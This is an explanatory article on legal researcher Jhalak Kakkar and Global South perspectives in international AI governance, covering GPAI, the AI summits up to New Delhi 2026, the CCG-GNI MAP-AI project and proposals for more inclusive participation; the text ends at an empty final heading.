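# Jhalak Kakkar on Global South perspectives in international AI governance

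## Jhalak Kakkar's work and the bodies that discuss AI rules

Jhalak M. Kakkar is an Indian legal researcher who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence, data and online platforms. She is Executive Director of the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre at National Law University Delhi, where she is also a visiting professor. Much of her recent work concerns who is represented in international talks on AI governance. A few rich countries and large companies build most AI systems and lead these talks, although the systems affect people in nearly every country. Kakkar and her colleagues argue that academics and civil society groups from India and other developing countries, as well as their governments, should have more influence on the talks.

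According to *Jhalak M. Kakkar*, an undated profile from the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), Kakkar began her career at PRS Legislative Research in New Delhi, where she spent six years giving Indian legislators non-partisan analysis of bills and budgets. She later earned a master's degree in law at Harvard and worked there as a visiting researcher on AI governance before joining CCG. She serves as an expert on a United Nations Broadband Commission working group on AI capacity building.

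CCG has worked on information technology law for more than a decade. In a joint press release, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) describes it as a centre that does research, advises on policy in India and abroad, trains others, and aims to bring Indian and Global South views to international forums. GNI is a forum in which technology companies, academics, rights groups and investors work on technology and human rights. Kakkar is an alternate member of its board for the academic constituency. GNI's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* lists the members of its AI working group, who include Google, Cloudflare, the bank BNP Paribas, CCG, the Digital Rights Foundation Pakistan and the Digital Agenda for Tanzania Initiative. In 2025 CCG and GNI launched *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI)*, a project to give underrepresented groups a larger part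 in international AI meetings. Most of the texts on this subject that carry Kakkar's name come from that partnership, and so from a network that includes AI companies as well as their critics.

### Who may speak and who may decide

"Global South" is a political label for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania outside the rich industrial group. These countries are very unequal. They include India, whose government approved a $1.25 billion national AI programme in 2024, and countries with hardly any computing capacity of their own. Kakkar also uses "Global Majority", a near-synonym that stresses population. According to the MAP-AI texts, more than 80% of humanity lives in these countries.

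Only governments negotiate and decide in a multilateral process, while civil society, academics, companies and engineers take part alongside them in a multistakeholder process. The term "multistakeholder" doesn't specify what taking part involves, and practice varies a good deal.

The UN General Assembly is multilateral, so only member states could vote when it decided to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, on 26 August 2025 according to the Centre for Communication Governance's *Ep.07 Looking Forward* (2025). The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy, also gives non-government participants a place in the discussion. At its main session on AI in June 2025, a director from Meta, a South African official and Kakkar spoke on the same panel and took questions from the audience, but the session could not adopt rules. Some bodies fall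 between these two. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data reports that a UN working group on data governance has 27 state and 27 non-state members, who work on recommendations together. The programme of the new Global Dialogue, in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, reserves one segment for statements by heads of delegation and other senior government representatives, followed by a plenary in which governments and other participants exchange views.

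Kakkar addressed this difference at the IGF session, as transcribed in Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025). She saw a shift towards multilateralism and asked instead for "participation that actually impacts outcomes and outputs". She argued that people at different points of the AI ecosystem notice different things, so rules drawn up without some of them will miss what they know. To explain why this applies to regions as well as professions, she compared AI with a toaster, which works in much the same way in the United States, Japan, Vietnam and India, whereas an AI system functions differently, and has different effects, from one setting to another.

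Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the Geneva-based Diplo Foundation, took a more reserved view on the same panel. He considered "multilateral versus multistakeholder" one of several false dichotomies and thought that ideally one would have both. But sometimes a choice is unavoidable, and governments have responsibilities that other participants lack. He asked that governments make the choice openly. The two positions are closer than they sound, because outside groups can change a text on which only governments vote if governments show them a draft early enough and explain what they did with the comments.

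Three sets of meetings matter most for the arguments that Kakkar and her co-authors make.

| Forum | Who belongs | Who decides | Do the results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Member governments, with experts who advise them | A council of the member governments | No |
| AI summits | No fixed membership; the host government invites governments, companies and others | Each government chooses whether to endorse the final declaration | No |
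| United Nations | 193 member states; other groups may join some meetings | The member states | The Global Digital Compact of 2024 and the resolution on the panel and Dialogue impose no legal duties on how states regulate AI |

The AI summits took place at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. India was the first Global South country to host one, and the Centre for Communication Governance's *Insights Document* presents this as an opening for countries that have so far been marginalised. None of these forums can order a company to change a model. They influence regulation indirectly, when national lawmakers borrow their definitions and principles.

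### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI began in June 2020 as a group of governments that wanted shared advice on the responsible use of AI. India was a founding member, and Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* dates its entry to 15 June. France and Canada provided the initial funding.

Alan Paic explained GPAI's structure at the 2023 IGF, in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). He headed the GPAI secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly rich market democracies. A ministerial council, which met once a year, and an executive council, which met three times a year, were at the top of GPAI and represented its member countries. A steering committee below them brought government representatives together with experts. The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which had working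 groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Support centres in Paris and Montreal, later joined by one in Tokyo, helped the experts with their projects.

Each GPAI working group ran projects and published reports. The multistakeholder experts' plenary combined the working groups' priorities and made recommendations to the member governments, which decided whether to act on them. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* opens with a notice that its contents are the experts' personal opinions and do not necessarily reflect the views of GPAI or its members.

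GPAI had 29 members at the time of Paic's talk. Those he named from emerging and developing economies included Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal. India had won the election for council chair in November 2022 with more than two-thirds of first-preference votes. It was incoming chair in 2023, lead chair in 2024 and outgoing chair in 2025. According to Digital Watch's automated summary of the 2023 session, Indian officials hoped to use the chairmanship to widen the membership and give GPAI an identity of its own, comparable to that of the World Health Organization in health.

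The outcome was more mixed. In December 2023, ministers meeting in New Delhi endorsed GPAI's "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, at another meeting in New Delhi chaired by India, the members agreed to combine GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI. In GPAI's summit report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw described the agreement as proof of India's leadership. The new partnership was clearly larger, with 44 countries on six continents, but it also tied GPAI more closely to the OECD, to which India and most other developing countries do not belong.

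Under the agreement, the partnership would also welcome new members, "including developing and emerging economies", if they were committed to the OECD Recommendation on AI. The Recommendation, which the OECD adopted in May 2019, consists of five principles for trustworthy AI and five policy recommendations to governments. According to a session description from the Internet Governance Forum, 48 countries (about a quarter of the UN's membership) and the European Union have adhered to it, including Egypt and eight Latin American and Caribbean states.

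For a developing country outside this group, the condition means accepting a statement of values that it probably had no part in drafting. Once it joins, it can help choose projects and priorities, but the basis of the partnership is already settled. A government that supports human rights and transparency in general terms would give up little by joining, because the OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, its principles are broad, and the G20, which includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, has adopted a similar set. The remaining objection is about who wrote the principles. At the 2024 summit, GPAI's members also reaffirmed their commitment to the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, which has nearly universal membership, but they asked new members to commit to the OECD text. At a health session of the same summit, Kartik Adapa, a regional adviser at the World Health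 Organization, called for the equitable inclusion of Global South countries in AI working groups and high-level advisory bodies, among them the OECD's.

The GPAI council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI summit there. India's IT ministry hosted the meeting, and ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired it. According to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026), the council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members and restated the aim of expanding "on the basis of shared values". Its priorities included live data on countries' computing capacity, analysis of AI agents, and work on agriculture. They also included a policy toolkit that GPAI intends to develop with governments and regional organisations outside its membership. This could matter to countries that have not joined, because they would help write a practical guide without having a seat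 on the council.

### Kakkar's part in GPAI

CCG's profile describes Kakkar, in the present tense, as an expert member of GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary and of its Data Governance working group. Tech Policy Press' contributor page, *Jhalak M. Kakkar*, has the same description. Neither page is dated. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* still lists her as a "Co-Lead", but the projects it lists as current are from 2024.

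In 2024, Kakkar helped lead a project on how governments supply data to AI developers. *The Role of Governments as a Provider of Data for AI*, a page from CEIMIA, the Montreal support centre, lists her as a GPAI expert and project co-lead. A November 2024 report repeats the title and adds "on leave since June 2024", but does not make clear whether she was on leave from GPAI or from CCG. She was speaking as CCG's director by June 2025. Her GPAI membership is confirmed for 2024 but not for the period since the merger with the OECD.

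Kakkar wrote neither of the project's two main reports. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), produced while she and Ching-Yi Liu of National Taiwan University co-led the project, examines four cases. In Britain, the National Health Service gave the AI company DeepMind the health records of 1.6 million patients for an app to detect kidney injury, without following existing safeguards. In Nigeria, the government gave its social protection database to a contractor, whose algorithm helped decide which of the urban poor would receive cash during the pandemic. In Taiwan, users of a state health app choose which approved companies may receive their data. In Colombia, a public body, an international organisation and farmers' groups pooled non-personal data to advise farmers on their crops. Adams and colleagues recommend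 non-personal data as a first step for hesitant governments.

They derived eight principles from these cases. Four set conditions for when a government should share data: public benefit, accountability for the resulting AI system, participation by the people the data describe, and fair treatment of those people. The other four concern how to share it, and cover transparency, security, limits on the amount of data, and human rights and privacy. They also found that governments have limited capacity to assess and oversee such deals, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

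Rogerson, Rahim and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence*, turned the principles into a checklist and tested it with national agencies in Uruguay and Turkey and with the government of Jigawa State in Nigeria. They treat a data protection law and a working regulator as prerequisites. Given the finding about capacity, this standard is demanding, because some of the governments with the most to gain from public-interest AI would have to build institutions before they could share any data. It is unknown whether Kakkar would draw that conclusion. A co-lead steers a project and need not agree with every sentence of its reports, and GPAI's member governments did not approve the second report.

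### Whose views the texts express

The same caution applies to the MAP-AI publications, where Kakkar's role varies. She co-wrote "How AI Companies Want to Be Governed, and What That Means for AI Governance" with GNI's Jason Pielemeier and Elonnai Hickok. All three are responsible for its argument, though joint authorship does not show who contributed which idea. The Insights Document for the New Delhi summit names Mago and Tewari as its authors in a footnote, which credits Kakkar and three others with "edits and inputs". Its positions belong to Mago and Tewari and to the two organisations that issued it. Kakkar's editing shows only that she was involved and probably that she broadly agreed.

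Other publications carry only CCG's name or the names of her staff. National Law University Delhi describes *Operationalising AI Safety*, launched in February 2026 at an event Kakkar helped to host, simply as CCG's report. *Mapping Faultlines*, by Jabeen, Choudaha and colleagues at CCG (2026), covers the discussions at the summit. Kakkar directs CCG but is not one of the authors, so their conclusions cannot be assumed to be hers.

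Her podcast interviews need similar care because the answers are her guests', though her questions give some indication of her interests. In August 2025 she asked the UN envoy Amandeep Gill about Global South participation. In the Centre for Communication Governance's *Window of Opportunity* (2026), she discussed AI sovereignty and open data with Martin Tisné, France's envoy for the Paris summit.

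The best evidence of what Kakkar thinks is the June 2025 IGF transcript, in which she speaks at length and in her own name. The transcript has repeated sentences and garbled phrases. The automated summary published above it is tidier but less reliable, and even gives the wrong name for Meta's representative.

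## What Kakkar and her co-authors want AI governance to cover

Kakkar's comparison of AI with a toaster matters for safety testing. If a system has different effects in different countries, a good test result in one doesn't show that it is safe in another. Shivani Mago and Shreya Tewari start from a similar idea in the Insights Document, which Kakkar and three others helped to edit. The Centre for Communication Governance introduced the document by claiming that AI's most immediate effects occur in multilingual, unequal societies with few resources. Governments that work mainly from Global North priorities or "abstract risk models" may therefore overlook these effects.

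The document is based on eight months of discussions on four continents with officials, companies, academics, foundations and civil society groups. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* lists events in three European cities (Oslo, Barcelona and Geneva) and in Buenos Aires, Cape Town and New Delhi. Mago and Tewari grouped what they heard under five of the summit's themes and added two more, on multistakeholder participation and Global South leadership.

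They do not give the number of participants, trace any point to a particular meeting or record who disagreed. Readers can learn which concerns recurred among the people CCG and GNI brought together, but not how common each harm is or whether nurses and farmers would rank the harms the same way. Better evidence is scarce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* describes harms in developing countries as under-documented and proposes a review of systems already in use. Digital Futures Lab plans to publish a report on AI safety harms across the Global South before the Swiss AI summit in 2027.

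### Safety rules and local institutions

Mago and Tewari want risk assessments to consider social and cultural conditions as well as technical performance. They warn against adopting Global North models uncritically, but do not explain in detail why a rule that works in Europe might fail elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that a transparency report protects people if journalists read it, a regulator investigates and a court can order compensation. Where these institutions are weak, a company can publish the same report without consequences. Brookings (2025), an American research institute, made a similar criticism at a webinar in February 2025, objecting to safety debates that favour Western perspectives and technical risk.

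*Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports a related dispute from a MAP-AI event about risk-based and rights-based laws. Under a risk-based law, regulators weigh the probability and severity of harm against the benefits, while a rights-based law sets minimum safeguards that no benefit can outweigh. Speakers feared that the risk-based approach favours technical evaluation and neglects structural problems, and they wanted governments to combine the two approaches. They also complained that experts develop safety benchmarks in isolation and then apply them everywhere.

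Tailored rules also burden companies. Jabeen and colleagues report that industry representatives at the same event put the regulatory burden on digital companies at 30 to 40 percent in some jurisdictions, though it is unclear what the percentage measures. If every country writes its own tests, a small company in Nairobi will find it harder to sell abroad than a large American one. This is a good reason to agree on common procedures, such as how to report a failure, while leaving the content of the tests to each country.

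### Access, language, work and control

Mago and Tewari argue that access to a model is of little use without electricity, connectivity, skills, a say in governance and accountability for harm. They want systems that run on the most basic hardware in common local use and that local organisations can sustain after the first grant ends. They also endorse public-interest AI, which developers build for public benefit and judge by that benefit, and "public option" AI, a publicly supported alternative to commercial services. Both would draw on digital public infrastructure, such as shared systems for digital identity and payments. They insist that this infrastructure respect rights and be open and accountable, but they do not estimate what any of it would cost.

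Kakkar and her co-authors also propose measuring AI projects against counterfactuals, or what would have happened without the system. For example, a chatbot with a million users has achieved little if a nurse-staffed telephone line would have served the same people better for the same money.

Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026) make more specific suggestions about access in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*: regional computing centres that researchers and public services could share, small models with publicly available weights that work over slow networks, and training for judges and civil servants who have to buy or assess AI. They call this a preliminary list and plan to develop the ideas into full proposals.

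Language determines who can use an AI system. Kakkar and Shashank Mohan, CCG's associate director, go further in *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article from the week of the summit. They predict that AI built without local languages and histories "will erase centuries of indigenous knowledge". They offer no evidence for this prediction, though a system trained on little local material is likely to represent it badly. To prevent this, they propose open multilingual datasets, to which India already contributes through Bhashini, a language platform, and AI Kosh, a data repository.

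Hickok and colleagues treat missing languages as a safety problem as well as a matter of inclusion. They propose grants of computing time, tests of cultural as well as linguistic competence, and community-managed data trusts. These trusts could conflict with the open datasets in the newspaper article. A community that wants payment or a veto has to keep some control over access, but anyone can use an open dataset, including the foreign companies that Kakkar and Mohan have in mind when they warn of "data colonialism".

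Mago and Tewari, like Kakkar and Mohan, argue that the people who prepare training data also need protection. These data labellers mark up text, images and recordings so that models can learn from them, often as gig workers without the benefits of formal employment. Mago and Tewari call for fair pay, transparency and social protection. They also want labour abuses to be investigated by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A country that raised standards alone might lose contracts to a cheaper neighbour, so regional agreements would probably work better than national rules.

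AI sovereignty usually means a state's ability to decide how AI is built and used on its territory. Mago and Tewari extend it to communities, because a government can own the computers, the data and the model and still impose the result on people who had no say. In their newspaper article, Kakkar and Mohan focus more on the state, urging India to pursue strategic autonomy and seek fair access to rare earth materials without having to join a geopolitical bloc. A government could do all of this without giving communities a say over AI. Subramanian and colleagues report that speakers at the MAP-AI event recognised that national control can undermine cooperation between countries. The speakers suggested cross-border incident reporting and common safety thresholds to limit the damage.

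### A hypothetical health chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a state government in India offers a health chatbot in Gondi, a central Indian language with little text online. The developer tests it on English medical questions translated into Gondi, and it answers 90% of them correctly. A woman in her eighth month of pregnancy then asks about a severe headache and swollen hands, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. She speaks instead of typing, mixing Gondi with Hindi and using a local phrase for the headache that wasn't in the test questions, and the chatbot recommends rest and water.

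The laboratory score was correct, but every question used to produce it was first written in English. The test also could not show that the phone belongs to her husband, who can read the exchange, or that the nearest hospital is three hours away.

Village health workers could write test questions from what patients tell them, and they might well catch the phrase before the launch. Recordings of spoken Gondi, made with the speakers' consent, would give the developer training data. A small model stored on the phone would work without a connection, though it would probably know less medicine than a large one. Better pay and conditions would protect labellers, and might indirectly help patients if experienced labellers stayed in the job. If a nurse could report the mistake to a public database, other districts could correct it, though that would be too late for this patient. Community control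 would let villagers insist that a health worker check every urgent case, or refuse the chatbot altogether, but none of these measures would shorten the three-hour trip to the hospital.

Repeating this work for every language would be expensive. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that industry representatives were concerned about testing across thousands of languages. Testing would have to begin with uses such as medicine and welfare payments, where a wrong answer can cause serious harm.

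### Safety at five stages

CCG also published a much longer treatment, *Operationalising AI Safety* (2026), with support from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Angelina Dash, Rishiti Choudaha, Vidya Subramanian and Tavishi wrote it, and Kakkar was one of two reviewers. *Operationalising AI Safety* divides the life of an AI system into five stages and lists risks, safeguards and considerations for the Global South for each. It draws on published research, laws, a meeting in New Delhi and interviews with experts from research, industry and civil society.

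At the first stage, inception and planning, developers should define what the system is and is not for, consult the people it will affect, look for foreseeable misuse and decide who is responsible for what. Dash and colleagues observe that multinational companies tend to carry over practices from their home countries and have little commercial reason to study the languages and power structures of markets they consider minor.

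At the next stage, data collection and preparation, developers should record where data came from, whether people consented and how the data has changed since. In government health systems in Zanzibar, some patients did not know who had access to their data or why, partly because officials struggled to translate their policies into Swahili. Paper records and verbal reports, which are more common in poorer countries, add errors and gaps. Dash and colleagues also describe a more encouraging case, the Uli dataset for detecting abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Its makers chose annotators who identify as women or as members of the LGBTQIA+ community in South Asia, and who could be expected to recognise abuse that others would miss.

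Designers can introduce bias during model design and training, the third stage, even when the dataset is representative. One healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to predict their future needs. It gave priority to white patients because Black patients with similar conditions had faced barriers to care and so had lower costs. Safeguards at this stage include fairness constraints, training against deliberately misleading inputs, and human oversight. Making a model robust against such inputs takes more data, which speakers of under-resourced languages lack. Human oversight also has limits. Studies that Dash and colleagues cite found that users in China, Brazil and India place heightened trust in algorithmic decisions, so telling them they are talking to a machine may not make them cautious enough.

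The fourth stage is verification and validation. Verification checks whether developers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does its job in the intended setting. Developers can run simulated attacks, controlled trials and audits, but they cannot specify a correct answer for every situation an adaptive system may meet, which is known as the oracle problem. Local testing is also weakened because many benchmarks for other languages are poor translations from English that contain errors and omit informal laws and traditions. Dash and colleagues want local people to help design the benchmarks and judge the answers.

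After deployment, the final stage, a system can become less accurate as the population, its behaviour or its illnesses change, so operators need to monitor results, collect incident reports and retrain the model. The Indian government's AI guidelines propose a national incident database to which developers would report voluntarily. Dash and colleagues add that auditors in the Global South should check for differences by caste, class and regional dialect, which Northern auditors may not think to examine.

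The stages give a ministry or a developer a usable order of work. But Kakkar and her co-authors acknowledge that they rely heavily on rules and examples from the European Union, Britain and the United States, because public information about other regions is limited. Many of their safeguards come from the EU's AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, so their criticism of imported models may also apply to their own proposals. They also say little about how to divide duties and costs between a foreign developer, a local company and the state, although a government with few staff would need advice on this most.

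### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Some researchers and campaigners would instead prioritize the risk that the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier systems, could help someone cause mass casualties or could escape human control. People can correct a bad translation after it has done harm, but they may be unable to recover from a catastrophe, and no country can keep one out with local rules. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records closing remarks that described the lack of coordination on frontier safety as real and urgent. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* shows that some civil society groups want to halt frontier development.

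Mago and Tewari do not reject this concern, but they argue that a narrow focus on long-term or existential risk needs to be "complemented" by attention to immediate harm, and that understanding present inequality can help people prepare for later dangers. Dash and colleagues are harsher, calling projections of an AI apocalypse inflated and a distraction from genuine immediate harms, though they also ask researchers to give equal weight to the full range of risks. Tewari and Hickok (2026) report in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* that many participants at the February meeting, particularly those from the Global South, thought safety was primarily about harms that are already happening.

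Writing in July, Hickok, Kakkar and their colleagues discuss dangerous capabilities at greater length. They note that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more sophisticated, and propose international cooperation against them. They also want to examine which emergency powers governments should have, including mandatory safety pauses, and how to prevent abuse of those powers. People who worry about catastrophe make similar proposals.

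Frontier risk also matters to the Global South. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* warns that the risks will probably fall hardest on states with the fewest resources to absorb a shock. Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law* reports that Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, speaking at the New Delhi summit, described immediate harm and frontier risk as two urgent realities and placed India where they meet.

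Money and trained staff are limited, which makes "complemented" hard to put into practice. Incident reporting and independent testing help with both kinds of risk, but other measures address only one. An audit for caste bias won't show whether a model can help design a weapon, and a pause in frontier training won't raise a data labeller's pay. Countries that host the leading developers could do most of the frontier testing while others focus on local harms. That would be efficient, but most of the world would then depend on a few governments' judgement about the largest risks, which is the kind of exclusion Kakkar and her colleagues oppose.

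### One agenda for very different countries

Another objection is that Global South countries are too varied to want the same things. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) classify countries by capability and priorities. They measure capability by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and judge priorities from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation.

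| Type | Examples | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Adopting external rules for safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Technological and regulatory autonomy |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Working through regional and multilateral bodies |

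Countries' resources differ widely. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the American total. Tewari and Hickok report that Pacific governments are still working on basic infrastructure and that many have no data protection framework. An incident database designed for India would be of little use to a government with no regulator to read the reports.

Kakkar and Mohan accept part of this objection. In the Hindustan Times article, they criticise international discussions that treat the Global South as a monolith, and ask India to show how diverse its countries are. They also want India to create space for the Global South as a whole. But India belongs to the group that seeks autonomy, and its interests will sometimes differ from those of countries that mainly want affordable services or workable rules.

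Cai and Guan expect Global South countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues in AI governance rather than become an organised "third pole" soon. Their examples are affordable computing power, open models, local-language data and AI in public services. Mago and Tewari share most of these aims. Cai and Guan's examples do not include protection for data labellers or community control over AI. Governments have more reason to resist both, since they compete for labelling contracts and may not welcome a local veto over their own systems. Kakkar and her co-authors are therefore more likely to find government allies for cheaper computing and better language data than for limits on what those governments and their contractors may do.

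## India's AI Impact Summit and the limits of participation

The governments that Kakkar and her co-authors hope to persuade met in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. India gave outside groups more ways to take part than earlier hosts had and opened the summit to the public, but only governments drafted the final declaration. Kakkar and her colleagues helped organise the outside participation and later criticised how little it had achieved.

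### How India took in outside views

India set up seven thematic working groups to prepare for the summit, and some of their chairs consulted civil society. IT for Change (2026), an Indian research and advocacy organisation, took part in three of these consultations, on skills, energy-efficient AI and access to AI resources. Expert engagement groups gave further advice. The government also accredited events that other organisations ran before the summit and put civil society sessions on the main programme.

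The summit's openness also caused problems. Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, reports that the main venue drew an estimated 50,000 people, many of them looking for jobs or funding. Queues and traffic made some speakers miss their panels. Delegates told Davison that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels, where people from technology, development and civil society had less chance to mix. According to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), attendees found the summit accessible to far more people than earlier ones but saw fewer of the leaders who make policy.

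By then governments had almost finished the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February. The declaration that India published on 21 February differs only in its list of endorsers and in small corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation. No public or private discussion in New Delhi that week changed the substance of the main document. An outside group could have influenced it only earlier, through a working group or by lobbying a government.

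A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, observed that hosts of earlier summits in the series had consistently reserved the second day for private talks between governments and companies, with very few civil society representatives present.

### MAP-AI's events

Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities* (2026) lists seven events between June and December 2025 as part of CCG and GNI's preparations for the summit. The Indian government accredited four of them. The Buenos Aires event brought together companies, investors, academics and civil society groups to discuss what the summit should cover, according to Global Network Initiative's *Official India AI Impact Pre-Summit event at CELE*. About 100 people joined the New Delhi event in November, where CCG launched a report on AI safety institutes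 for the Global South. Over the same months, the two organisations pressed Indian officials to include civil society and academics, and they believe this contributed to the government's openness. They also paid for about 50 experts, mostly from the Global Majority, to travel to the summit.

On 16 February, nearly 300 academics and civil society participants met to share research and prepare for the week. The larger public event, an official satellite event of the summit, followed on 17 February and drew over 400 people from more than 55 countries. Of the attendees whom the organisers classified by sector, 40% came from civil society, 15% from foundations, 13% from governments, and 10% each from industry and academia. By region, 31% came from South Asia, 22% from North America, 18% from Africa and 7% from Latin America. North Americans outnumbered Africans even though the event was held in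 India, was designed to amplify the Global South and offered travel grants. Google and Amazon were among the sponsors.

Global Network Initiative's *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026), a draft agenda from five days before the event, lists Kakkar as moderator of a plenary panel on Global South leadership. The planned speakers were Amit Shukla of India's foreign ministry, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, the GPAI expert Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, Olivier Twagirayezu of a Rwandan technology centre and the Dutch ambassador-at-large Harry Verweij. National Law University Delhi's *Strategic Multistakeholder Dialogue on AI Governance (17th February, 2026)* (2026) confirms that Shukla, Ravindran and Verweij attended and that Kakkar was one of the event's four hosts, but it does not list the panellists. IT for Change records only that Gurumurthy was invited.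 None of these sources confirms who sat on the panel or whether Kakkar moderated it.

Jabeen and colleagues summarised the plenaries of both days without naming the speakers, so no remark can be matched to this panel. One speaker described the Global South as "a position, and not a place". Panellists argued that outsiders had imposed the label on very different countries to make them easier to understand. Another speaker rejected the division between North and South, arguing that no country has yet worked out how to design trustworthy AI and that countries may have more in common than the labels suggest.

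One panellist warned that a consultation can include more people without shifting power. Others objected to treating civil society as friction in an otherwise efficient system, since it knows things that policymakers cannot learn elsewhere. Some thought that a truly inclusive meeting ought to be uncomfortable because it brings disputes into the open. Global Network Initiative's *On the eve of the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a press release about the same event, is more positive. It reports that speakers described Global South countries as moving from the margins to active agenda-setting. In the account by Jabeen and colleagues, these countries have yet to complete that move.

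### The case against the summit series

A month after the summit, Kakkar and three co-authors published their joint criticism in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four lead GNI and the other two lead CCG.

They credit India with turning the discussion towards the needs of the Global Majority, after three summits that concentrated on frontier risks, safety research and public-interest AI. They welcome the attention to access, local innovation and sovereignty, and the new openings for researchers and civil society. But they consider the summits closer to trade shows than to serious governance talks. Although more people from outside government and business now attend, these participants still have little influence on the agenda or the outcome.

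The authors support this with a short history. Civil society had a small role at Bletchley. Paris had a multistakeholder steering committee and working groups, but their effect varied and access to the main summit was restricted. In New Delhi, the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", so the host could withdraw them. Civil society was not allowed to attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. The authors also point to the summit's best-known photograph, in which Modi holds hands with mostly American technology executives, all men.

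The most striking claim is the exclusion on the day of the speech. The only evidence given for it is the authors' own account, which does not explain who enforced the exclusion or how widely it applied. Davison reports that the philanthropist Bill Gates was due to give a keynote that Thursday and cancelled hours beforehand, so there were probably exceptions for prominent guests. Such exceptions would be consistent with the authors' complaint, because the host would still be the one granting them.

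From this history they draw four faults.

The summit series has no governing framework. It has no secretariat, multi-year agenda or public procedure for choosing hosts, so civil society groups cannot plan their work or raise money in time. The authors cite Switzerland, which was confirmed as the 2027 host only in New Delhi, but this example overstates the surprise. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced the plan to host in June 2025, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026) repeated it in January 2026, with the funding already secured. A group that followed Swiss announcements had two years to prepare, though it still could not have learned how the choice was made or whether another country might have bid.

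Nobody tracks commitments from one summit to the next, so governments and companies can drop their promises in between, and groups that spent money to attend have no way to find out whether their demands had any effect.

The routes for outside input are also unclear. Hosts have no standard method for collecting contributions, combining them and passing them to the people who draft the outcome. Invitations come late, and the process changes with every host.

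Finally, the authors fear that fewer people from the Global Majority will come to Geneva, which is expensive and far away for most of them. They also describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels while leaving it out of decisions.

### The remedies

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) and CCG had already published their proposals on 26 February 2026, in GNI's *From Delhi to Geneva*. The March article describes it as having nine priorities, but the document has ten points. The table sorts these points by fault, a grouping that does not appear in the document.

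| Fault | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| No governing framework | Clarify how governments will choose hosts, coordinate themes and arrange participation, and connect the summits with UN meetings |
| No tracking of commitments | Evaluate progress on old commitments as well as announcing new ones |
| Unclear routes for input | Hold regular open consultations on a published timetable; take input in several forms, including written submissions and regional meetings; give outside groups a structured part in shaping the agenda and drafting outcomes; publish submissions and explain how they affected decisions; learn from internet governance |
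| Limited engagement | Consult people at conferences they already attend, especially in the Global Majority; help with visas and travel costs; build the agenda around underrepresented groups, using work such as the Insights Document |

Five of the ten points concern ways to give input, and these are the most practical. The proposals on the first two faults are much less detailed. GNI and CCG do not suggest who should evaluate old commitments or what should happen if a government has ignored them. They ask for clarity about future hosts, though the article criticizes the lack of a secretariat. None of the ten points would give civil society a vote.

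The document suggests involving outsiders in drafting through working groups, steering committees or expert advisory groups. India had working groups and expert groups, and Paris had a steering committee, but these bodies lacked a dependable connection to the officials who wrote the declaration. Creating another such body would therefore not be enough. A requirement to publish a summary of what contributors asked for, and what the drafters did with it, would address this problem more directly and require few resources.

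### The declaration and its endorsers

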